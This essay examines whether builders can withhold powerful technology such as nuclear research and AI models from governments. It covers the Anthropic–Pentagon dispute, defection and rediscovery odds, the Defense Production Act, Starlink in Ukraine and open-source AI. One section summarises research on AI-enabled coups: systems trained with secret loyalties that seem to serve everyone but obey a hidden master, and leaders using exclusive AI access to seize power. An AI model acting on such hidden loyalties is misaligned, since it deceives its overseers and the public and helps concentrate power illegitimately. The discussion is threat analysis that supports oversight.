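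Government lawyers argued that reports of Anthropic's rising revenue in April and June showed that its reputation had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. The growth shows that Anthropic could grow during the dispute, but not what the bans would have done if nobody had stopped them.

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November. The company had priced them at $83, and they closed at $97.17, about 17 per cent higher. They had fallen to around $88 by the next morning, when Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Investors evidently did not think the designation would ruin the company, although nobody knows what they would have paid without it. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts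 would have found it much harder to keep refusing.

The dispute hurt the government too. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had ended contracts and were having to rebuild products that used Claude. The Department also gave up a tool that Hegseth had praised three days before banning it. Michael said that by November the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. There is no public information on whether the replacements are as good, so it is hard to say how much the military lost.

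Anthropic did not change the policy it objected to. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule still applies to new AI contracts. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but that statement does not cover other companies' models. Anthropic did avoid agreeing to either use of its own product, which matters if it refused partly to stay out of something it thought wrong. But unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court disagrees with Katsas, the next supplier that asks for such limits will know that the Pentagon can lawfully exclude it as a security risk, as well as take its business elsewhere.

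## Why does withholding tend to break down?

Builders who sincerely want to withhold a tool can fail in four ways. One of the builders may defect, an outsider may make the same discovery, another supplier may sell the state something similar, or the state may force the builders to hand the tool over. These failures have different causes, so a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

### Defection

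If any member of a group can give a secret away, the secret is safe only while all of them keep it. Suppose that n people each hold out with probability p, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them hold out is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance that all hold out = pⁿ

| People (n) | Chance that each holds out (p) | Chance that all hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 54% |
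| 12 | 90% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

If each of Heisenberg's twelve physicists had been 95 per cent likely to keep a pact, the chance of all twelve keeping it would have been about 54 per cent. They would also have had to keep it for years. If each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping it in any one year, the chance that all twelve would keep it for ten years would be about 30 per cent.

Colleagues rarely decide independently, though, and this can help them hold out together. Suppose each of the twelve is 99 per cent likely to hold out if they face a shared danger, such as a war, but only 9 per cent likely otherwise, and there is a 90 per cent chance of that danger. Each person's overall chance of holding out is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all twelve do rises from 28 to about 80 per cent. Something like this happened in 1940, when the fall of France pushed American physicists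 and editors towards secrecy at the same time. But correlated choices also make failures larger. If the danger never comes, about eleven of the twelve give way, compared with the one or two expected if they decided independently.

Withholding can break down even when nobody is greedy or disloyal. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each member estimates the step's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is far too high.

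Suppose publishing would do one unit of harm, and each scientist's estimate of its effect is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single scientist has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. With five scientists, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent, and with twelve it is 87 per cent.

The three philosophers recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own estimates suggest, for example by discussing the question and following the group's view. Had Joliot followed that advice in 1939, he would have waited, because most of the other physicists Szilard's friends had approached were ready to delay publication. But the advice can also count against withholding. If only one company can supply a useful tool, that company can block its use alone, and its judgement may be too pessimistic.

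Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on the bomb. A German communist who had fled to Britain, he joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first test in 1949, before Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Historians usually estimate that he and other spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

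The US government had guards, censors and security officers, and still failed to keep this secret. Scientists who voluntarily agree to withhold a technology from the state have none of these. Catching Fuchs would not have been enough, because Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the same laboratory, was also passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and neither man knew about the other.

The best reply is that builders can reduce the number of people who have to be trusted. Breit did this in 1940 by working through a few journal editors instead of every physicist in the country. A company can likewise limit how many employees can copy a finished AI model. The formula also fits secrets and computer files much better than it fits labour, because one engineer in a team of a hundred can give away everything the team has made by copying the model, but cannot do the work of the other 99 if they strike.

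### Rediscovery

Even if nobody talks, other people may make the same discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend on the existing stock of knowledge as well as on talent. Once the necessary knowledge is available, several people are likely to arrive at the same invention.

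The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. He thought that most discoveries were at least potentially multiple, and that many seem to have a single author only because other scientists saw the published result and stopped working on the problem. If he was right, withholding a result may even make rediscovery more likely, since rivals unaware that somebody has succeeded will keep working.

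These lists do not show how often rediscovery happens, because nobody has a matching list of the discoveries that only one person could have made at the time. The rate also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. Two people may share a general idea while only one knows how to make it work, and a government usually needs the working version.

In the early summer of 1940, during Szilard's embargo, Turner withheld his paper on plutonium, but this did not stop groups in Germany and Britain from having much the same idea. That July, Weizsäcker suggested in a report to German Army Ordnance that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could serve as an explosive. He thought the element would be neptunium, not plutonium, but the military idea was much the same. Germany never made any plutonium, however. In Britain, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather also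 worked out that plutonium should undergo fission.

A simple calculation shows how much one group can achieve by keeping quiet. Suppose that each group working on a problem has a 20 per cent chance of solving it in any year, independently of the others. A single group takes five years on average. With k groups, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, so the average wait is 1/(1 − 0.8ᵏ) years.

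| Groups working towards supplying the state | Chance of success each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 59% | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 20% | 5.0 years |

The first of five groups to withdraw delays the discovery by about two and a half months. The fourth adds more than two years, and the fifth prevents the discovery for as long as nobody else takes up the work. A group that doubts others will follow therefore has little reason to withdraw first, even though withdrawing together would have a large effect.

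The groups may also learn from one another. Flerov inferred from the missing articles that a bomb was worth pursuing, and everyone learns from a successful test that a weapon is possible. Either kind of news would raise the model's 20 per cent figure. Withholding works best against rediscovery when few groups can do the work and the result is hard to guess. Fermi's figure for graphite met both conditions reasonably well, because it depended on a careful measurement, which Bothe got wrong.

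### Substitution

The Pentagon found other suppliers after Google left Maven and again after Anthropic refused its terms. In 2025 Microsoft went further than either company by withdrawing services that a foreign military was already using.

In August 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

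The unit had apparently moved its data by then. The *Guardian* reported that up to 8,000 terabytes had left a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance. Storage is easy to replace because several companies sell nearly the same thing. The AI services may have been harder, since software built around one company's services often needs rewriting before it will run on another's.

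A government may not need a willing supplier of AI models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model. The developer cannot monitor what a ministry does with its copy or take the copy back. Even if every company with a closed model refused a government's terms, the government could still use the best open-weight model.

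The lag between open and closed models thus roughly measures how long such a refusal could deny a government a given level of performance. In late 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. Some of the apparent change may come from the difference in method. Both estimates also describe general ability, so a government that wants one specialised skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, may have to wait longer for a good enough open model.

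The best reply is that relying on a substitute can still hurt the government, particularly if the substitute arrives late in a war. With an open model, the government also has to arrange the computers, security checks and skilled staff that a closed supplier would provide. This reply is strongest when the government urgently needs the best tool available and last year's model won't do.

### Compulsion

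American law gives officials more power to keep an invention secret than to make someone build one. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes disclosure would harm national security. The patent office withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Officials renew most orders year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

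The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists patent office figures showing 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. A video, *Your patent sucks*, gives a more recent total of 6,543. Few orders fall on private inventors in whose work the government has no stake. There were none in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

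By the time a secrecy order stops an inventor from telling other people about an invention, the government has already learned how it works from the patent application. Someone who wants to withhold an invention from the American government would do better to keep it as a trade secret than to apply for a patent. Szilard's 1934 tactic of lodging a secret patent with a friendly government can keep an invention only from foreign states.

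The Atomic Energy Act goes further but covers only nuclear technology. Congress rewrote it in 1954 to let companies own reactors, but only under licence, and kept the rule that information about weapons is secret from the moment it is created. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the government can take back nuclear material and run a licensed plant, but it must pay compensation.

Even nuclear secrecy has faced constitutional challenges. In 1979 the Energy Department obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, although the information was already public. A court lifted the injunction after the article appeared elsewhere. In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, Kraemer and Gostin (2012) find that the government can silence people who learned classified information through a security clearance.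 But courts are very suspicious of orders that block publication in advance, and the government would have a harder time suppressing unclassified research.

To get hold of a tool, officials would more likely turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Title I of the act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which it does routinely. The government can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that the president chooses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, showing that officials have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

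Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. If it asks for Claude as it is, but without the contractual limits, officials could say they want an existing product on different terms, and the law's broad language on conditions would help them. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone, and by default the regulations let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though neither side has a decisive argument.

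The government might instead order Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain requests. This looks much more like demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. Courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves choices about what it should express, so forced retraining would violate the First Amendment. The courts have not settled this question.

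The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, so the easier demand might have been enough. But if the model had still refused some tasks, officials would have had to make the harder demand too.

The availability of other suppliers may also make compulsion harder to justify in court, though it makes compulsion less necessary. Before using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That would be awkward to claim about Claude while rivals are offering their models on the Pentagon's terms.

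Hegseth never tested the law. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that using the Act this way would be unprecedented. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the time it announced the supply chain risk designation. But a threat can work without a court ruling. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene. The government might then have the tool while the case went on.

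Congress has also limited the Act. The original law let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving that date to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that the stopgap law Trump signed in early September extended the powers.

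A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit the priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would protect builders less than it seems to, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority.

The best reply to the threat of compulsion is that courts and employees can slow it down. An order under the Act binds the company, but its engineers can resign before they retrain the model. Resignations help little, though, if the finished tool already does what the government wants.

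### When can withholding last?

Delaying the state's access can be enough if the danger is temporary, as it was with wartime Germany, or in a democracy where an election or a new law may change what the government is allowed to do. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, and a refusal that held for a year or two might give it time to do so. Delay helps much less against a secure dictatorship, which can wait, or when nobody is using the extra time to build a defence or negotiate an agreement.

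For decades, states themselves have given up powerful technologies. They have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on the count, and abandoned most of them. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s, gave up in the 1960s and has never built one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got beyond the design stage.

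These cases are evidence that not everything possible gets built. There may be more of them than anyone knows, since a rejected proposal leaves fewer traces than a weapon. But governments made most of the decisions not to build, often because the technology was expensive, risky or not much better than what they already had. Such restraint lasts when the state has little use for the technology or fears what would follow if others had it too, whereas builders who withhold a technology usually face a state that wants it.

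Withholding is also easier when the technology takes many years to develop, earns nothing during that time and belongs to a single institution that can cancel it. Nuclear-powered aircraft fitted this description fairly well, but AI does not, because companies can sell each new model to ordinary customers while they work on the next.

AI is easier to withhold than most software because the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. High costs also keep the number of builders small, which makes defection, rediscovery and substitution less likely. If three companies each have a 90 per cent chance of holding out, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for twelve companies.

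This protection is strongest before anyone has trained the model. Training may be very expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so a single thief or defector can undo the protection. It also disappears if a cheaper training method lets more builders afford to train the model.

When only a few companies can build a technology, their own government has more power over them. It can find three large companies and their data centres much more easily than a thousand small workshops, and it can withhold permits, electricity or chips from those companies. ASML has never sold its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the export. ASML's near-monopoly made that refusal effective, but the government decided who could buy.

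## Does withholding concentrate power in the builders?

Builders who keep a decisive tool from the state may end up with the power they didn't want the state to have. This objection applies well to a company that keeps a working tool for itself, but hardly at all to a scientist who refuses to help build one. Making the tool widely available would prevent a monopoly, but would also give it to the governments and violent groups that builders have most reason to fear.

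### The state's monopoly on force

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows. A nightclub can employ a bouncer, for example, because the law lets him throw people out. A company with its own army and its own rules about when to fight would be a rival to the state.

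Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made a similar argument about AI in March 2026, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. It has five steps:

1. Law binds only those whom somebody can force to obey it.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but not North Korea.
3. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military.
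4. The United States cannot tolerate an independent power of this kind.
5. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson accepts that current models are far too weak to rival the military. His third step depends on a forecast he borrows from Amodei.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches the same conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect the public if a private militia can defeat it. Americans may therefore own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Many people in the AI industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so a company that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own one. If a superintelligent AI obeyed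 its owner, Smith adds, the owner would rule the world in practice, and several such owners would be warlords. Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes Hegseth's style, but he thinks Anthropic must either submit to the nation-state or try to overthrow it.

### Does predicting retaliation justify it?

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, agrees that powerful governments may well retaliate as Thompson predicts. But he thinks Thompson goes from predicting retaliation to telling people to accept it. A shopkeeper may be right that a gang will burn down his shop if he doesn't pay, but that does not make the gang's demand fair.

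Thompson says he would prefer elected leaders to make these decisions, but he presents his main argument as independent of democracy, and Smith applies his to any nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise". Their reasoning therefore fits Saddam Hussein's Iraq equally well. It correctly predicts that Saddam would not tolerate al-Shahristani's refusal to work on a bomb, but it doesn't show that al-Shahristani should have built one. Concluding that a state ought to have a tool requires a further premise about that state, such as that voters can remove its leaders. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, supplies that premise and reads Thompson as arguing against rule by corporations. He quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who read the same passage as "a full-throated case for fascism".

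Wiblin also doubts that fear of private power explains what the Pentagon did. A government that thought companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably regulate all of them and try to stop China from stealing the designs. The Pentagon instead punished one company and bought from its rivals, whose models would be just as dangerous in private hands. This is good evidence about the government's motives in 2026, but it does not refute Thompson's forecast, because a later government might act for the reasons he gives.

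### Which forms of withholding give the builder power?

Anthropic asked for a veto over two uses of its model, but Thompson and Smith write as if it wanted to control the military's AI. A company does not acquire autonomous weapons by refusing to let the army put its model in them. Weber's monopoly concerns who may use force, and refusing to help someone use force does not break that monopoly.

How much power a builder gains depends on what it still has after refusing:

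| Form of withholding | What the builder has afterwards | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of labour | Skills, but no tool | Hardly, unless a strike can paralyse the state |
| Non-publication | Knowledge that could lead to a tool | Only weakly, until someone builds it |
| Conditional supply | A working tool and a veto over some of the state's uses | Partly, and more if the state depends on the tool |
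| Retention | A working tool that the state lacks | Fully, if the tool is decisive |

Wiener did not gain any missiles by withholding his missile paper, and the academics who boycotted Star Wars had no missile shield to keep for themselves. Veblen's general strike is a harder case because his engineers, though they would have owned no weapons, planned to run the country's industry once the strike had succeeded.

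When a company supplies a technology on conditions, its veto matters less than it first seems, because the company has the technology whatever the contract allows. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms and allowed every lawful use, officials would have gained power without taking much from the company, which would still have had Claude, its researchers and its computers. A government worried about private ownership of a decisive AI would have to regulate the companies, own the AI itself or keep any one company from getting far ahead.

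A veto can still be dangerous if the state depends on the tool and the supplier can withdraw it suddenly. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's contract did not let the company cut off the military without warning. Elon Musk, however, could cut off Ukraine suddenly.

### Starlink over Crimea

Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, days after the full-scale Russian invasion began (Kuragina, 2026, *Tethered to Starlink*). The Ukrainian army came to rely on them to command troops, watch live video from drones and direct artillery.

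On the night of 16 September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their Starlink connection before they arrived. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Elon Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. According to Snopes (2023), Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want to escalate the war. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage. In another correction, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had mistakenly believed that Musk first decided on the policy of withholding coverage that night.

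Ukrainians involved in the attack say instead that the connection stopped abruptly 70 kilometres from the target, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *UP*. But a drone entering an area without coverage would also lose its connection abruptly, so this does not settle whether anyone switched the service off. On either account, a businessman decided that a country at war could not use his network for an attack.

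Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have activated it if President Biden had ordered him to. Snopes asked the US Treasury about the sanctions but had received no reply when it published. If Musk meant what he said about Biden, he was withholding the service from a foreign government without challenging his own.

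Arise News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown* relates a more serious allegation about events later that month. Three people told Reuters that Musk had ordered a shutdown in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Employees then deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connections, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later recaptured the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which part was wrong.

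After the failed attack on Sevastopol, Ukraine modified its sea drones. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the control of attack drones through Starlink. Defense News (2023) reported that by June the Pentagon had hired SpaceX to provide communications to Ukraine. It also paid for Ukraine to use Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink. A second contract raised the number of Ukrainian terminals with Starshield access from 500 to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

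Under these contracts, Washington gained power over Ukraine's operations, though Ukraine benefited at first. In early 2026 SpaceX stopped ordinary terminals from working above a certain speed, so that Russian drones couldn't use them. Ukrainian drones could keep flying because they had access to Starshield (Meduza, *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink*, 2026). In February SpaceX and Ukraine also drew up a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest. A Ukrainian defence adviser said that Russian command at the front had collapsed, but according to a Russian military blog, radios still worked (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, 2026).

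On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. Two American officials and a Western official said the order had come from inside the White House, according to Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made any such request, and Musk said that any limits on Starshield were up to the military or the president. Kuragina cites figures showing that on the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average. The limits ended on 24 October, but President Zelensky said on 12 November that they were back.

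From Washington's point of view, the contracts solved the problem of private control. But Ukraine still depended on someone else's decision, and now had to ask Trump for permission to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. Ukraine needed a second supplier more than a different owner for the existing one, but no other service can yet fully replace Starshield.

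### How secrecy creates a hierarchy

Keeping a tool secret also changes who has power within the organisation that built it. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had run an industrial research laboratory, described this effect in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. In open science, researchers gain status by publishing, so a newcomer with a good idea can win support from outsiders. In a secret project, researchers depend on their superiors' favour, and access to deeper secrets becomes a mark of rank.

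Kantrowitz thought secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. Powerful people "cherish" some errors because their prestige, politics or money depends on them. In open science, critics can attack these errors in journals and at meetings, but inside a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful side usually wins.

Kantrowitz also thought that corruption spreads through secret organisations as people see colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and get away with it. He pointed to President Reagan's 1982 order on classification, which forbade officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and read those prohibitions as a guide to what people use secrecy for. Because corruption takes time to spread, he thought secrecy could work well in an emergency, as it did for the new scientific organisations of the Second World War.

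Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness, and he gave few examples. The US National Security Agency has done secret technical work for decades without obviously failing, and companies often develop successful products in secret. His point about insiders' power needs less evidence. *Security Classification of Information* explains that when officials claim special knowledge they can't share, citizens and most members of Congress have to accept their decisions. People outside an AI company are in the same position when the company says a model is too dangerous to release.

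### Could a company's leaders seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems could do the work of those helpers, a few leaders could seize power without them. Davidson and his colleagues treat the heads of AI companies as possible coup leaders, alongside presidents and generals.

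They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that openly obey them instead of the law. They could also train systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone but obey a hidden master when it mattered. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Withholding AI from the state contributes most directly to the danger of exclusive access. But supplying it does not remove the other two dangers, secret loyalty and unconditional obedience. A company head planning a coup with secretly loyal AI would want the army to use it, and a president planning one would want AI that never refused an order. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons therefore works against one kind of coup, because it keeps people in the chain of command who could refuse.

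Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the warnings concern AI systems more capable and reliable than today's. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI to help with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access for several parties that can watch one another. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* credits AI leaders with thinking publicly about limits on their own power, but compares the result to enlightened absolutism, in which a well-meaning monarch restrains himself.

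### Who got Mythos?

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a milder example of exclusive access. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding software weaknesses to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with similar tools could exploit them.

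Anthropic chose who got access, and no American law required it to ask permission first. The government negotiated with Anthropic and, if press reports about the National Security Agency and NASA are right, also used the tool. Anthropic was therefore sharing it with the state while keeping it from most of the public.

Choosing the partners gave Anthropic real power to decide whose software would get early protection. Google and Amazon had also invested in the company. But a public release would have helped criminals as well as defenders, and giving the model only to the government would have given intelligence agencies a tool for breaking into systems whose owners had no chance to repair them. A Stratechery summary that month was sceptical of Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous to release, but found the company's position more worrying if the claim was true.

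### Bohr and Hall on sharing the bomb

The obvious remedy for the danger of a single owner is to have many owners. Niels Bohr wanted governments to share knowledge by agreement. While helping to build the bomb, he tried to persuade British and American leaders to tell their Soviet allies about it, according to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*. He thought secret research would make each side fear the other's next breakthrough and drive an arms race. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Soviets. In June 1950, Bohr appealed to the United Nations for an "open world" in which countries would have free access to information about one another.

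Bohr's plan would have worked only if the Soviet Union opened its laboratories too. Kantrowitz thought a democracy would gain even if its rival stayed closed, because open research corrects its errors faster. His argument is more plausible for general research than for a finished weapon design, which a rival can copy. Kantrowitz accepted this distinction for Star Wars. He wanted open research on how to tell real warheads from decoys, but thought governments should guard the designs of the decoys.

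Theodore Hall was 19 when he began passing secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union in 1944. More than fifty years later, he explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, particularly if a postwar depression made the United States more aggressive. He also conceded that he had been immature and far too sure of himself.

Hall's fear of an American monopoly was reasonable, but his remedy gave the bomb to Stalin, who had no voters or free press to restrain him. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States did not use the bomb again in the four years before the Soviet Union had one. Hall's defenders can reply that it might have used one later, for instance in Korea, if the Soviet Union had been unable to retaliate. Nobody can test that claim, and Hall, at 19, was in no position to judge it for everyone else.

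### Open source and many developers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes an economic case for sharing software in *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* (2025). A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but requires those who distribute a modified version to share its source code. Buterin worries that large organisations can keep extending their lead. Suppose one company has twice the resources of another and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows by 5 per cent. After twenty years the larger company has about five times the resources of the smaller. In the past, ideas spread and helped others catch up, but a company can now sell access to software without letting customers study or change it. Copyleft helps more of that knowledge spread.

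Buterin does not think openness removes every danger from AI. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That would require extensive central control over hardware, even if the software were open.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends competition between developers in an essay on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He compares AI to industrialisation rather than to a nuclear weapon, because it will affect the whole economy. Governments dealt with industry by banning particular harmful uses, without needing to own every factory. With many developers, no single company or official would decide how everyone's AI behaved. This is a good answer to Smith's scenario of one owner ruling the world, provided that no developer gets far ahead of the others. But developers who fear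 falling behind may spend less time on safety.

Having many developers also makes it harder to keep AI from a coercive state. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an openly available Meta model for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Patel accepts that even if the leading companies refused to provide mass surveillance tools, governments could get them before long, because other developers would catch up.

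Violent groups may also benefit. Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a deadly virus and order it from a laboratory. The example is speculative and leaves out obstacles a real attacker would face, but terrorists have learned from public discussion before. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

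Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, finds that more openness would probably be good for society in the short term, but that its later effects are much harder to judge. A company can give outsiders some control by disclosing how it tests a model, without releasing the weights. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model hands over the model itself and cannot be undone.

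Thompson favours open-source AI because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. If AI became that destructive, giving everyone a copy would threaten the state's monopoly on force even more than leaving it with a few companies that the government can regulate. If AI stays much weaker, wide access and private ownership are both safer. In either case, builders who release their AI to everyone lose their leverage, since the state can use it without asking them.

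## Who is entitled to decide what a state may use?

Critics also object that builders who withhold a tool answer to nobody, and that the government should decide which tools the state uses because voters elect it. The objection is strong against a builder who decides for everyone. It is much weaker against one who offers to sell on conditions that officials can reject, and it hardly applies to someone who simply declines to do the work.

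### From Ridenour to Luckey

Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had helped run MIT's wartime radar laboratory, argued against Wiener in *The American Scholar* in 1947 that society as a whole should judge how science is used, through its elected government. He thought scientists had no better claim to judge than other citizens. The scientific panel of 1945 had similarly disclaimed special competence in political and military problems.

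Fenwick, who admired Wiener's refusal, gave two reasons to doubt that scientists would judge well. Nobody can tell in advance which results will be useful in war, so a scientist who wanted to withhold dangerous work might have to withhold everything new. Scientists, including Einstein, had themselves brought fission to the government's attention, so they could hardly put all the blame on the military.

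Einstein joined the exchange in *The American Scholar* that summer, but he was more worried about funding. He expected research to depend increasingly on the state, and he wanted people who understood scholarship, not the armed forces, to distribute the grants. His point weakens Ridenour's case a little, because if the military pays for most research, it will make many of the decisions that Ridenour wanted to leave to society.

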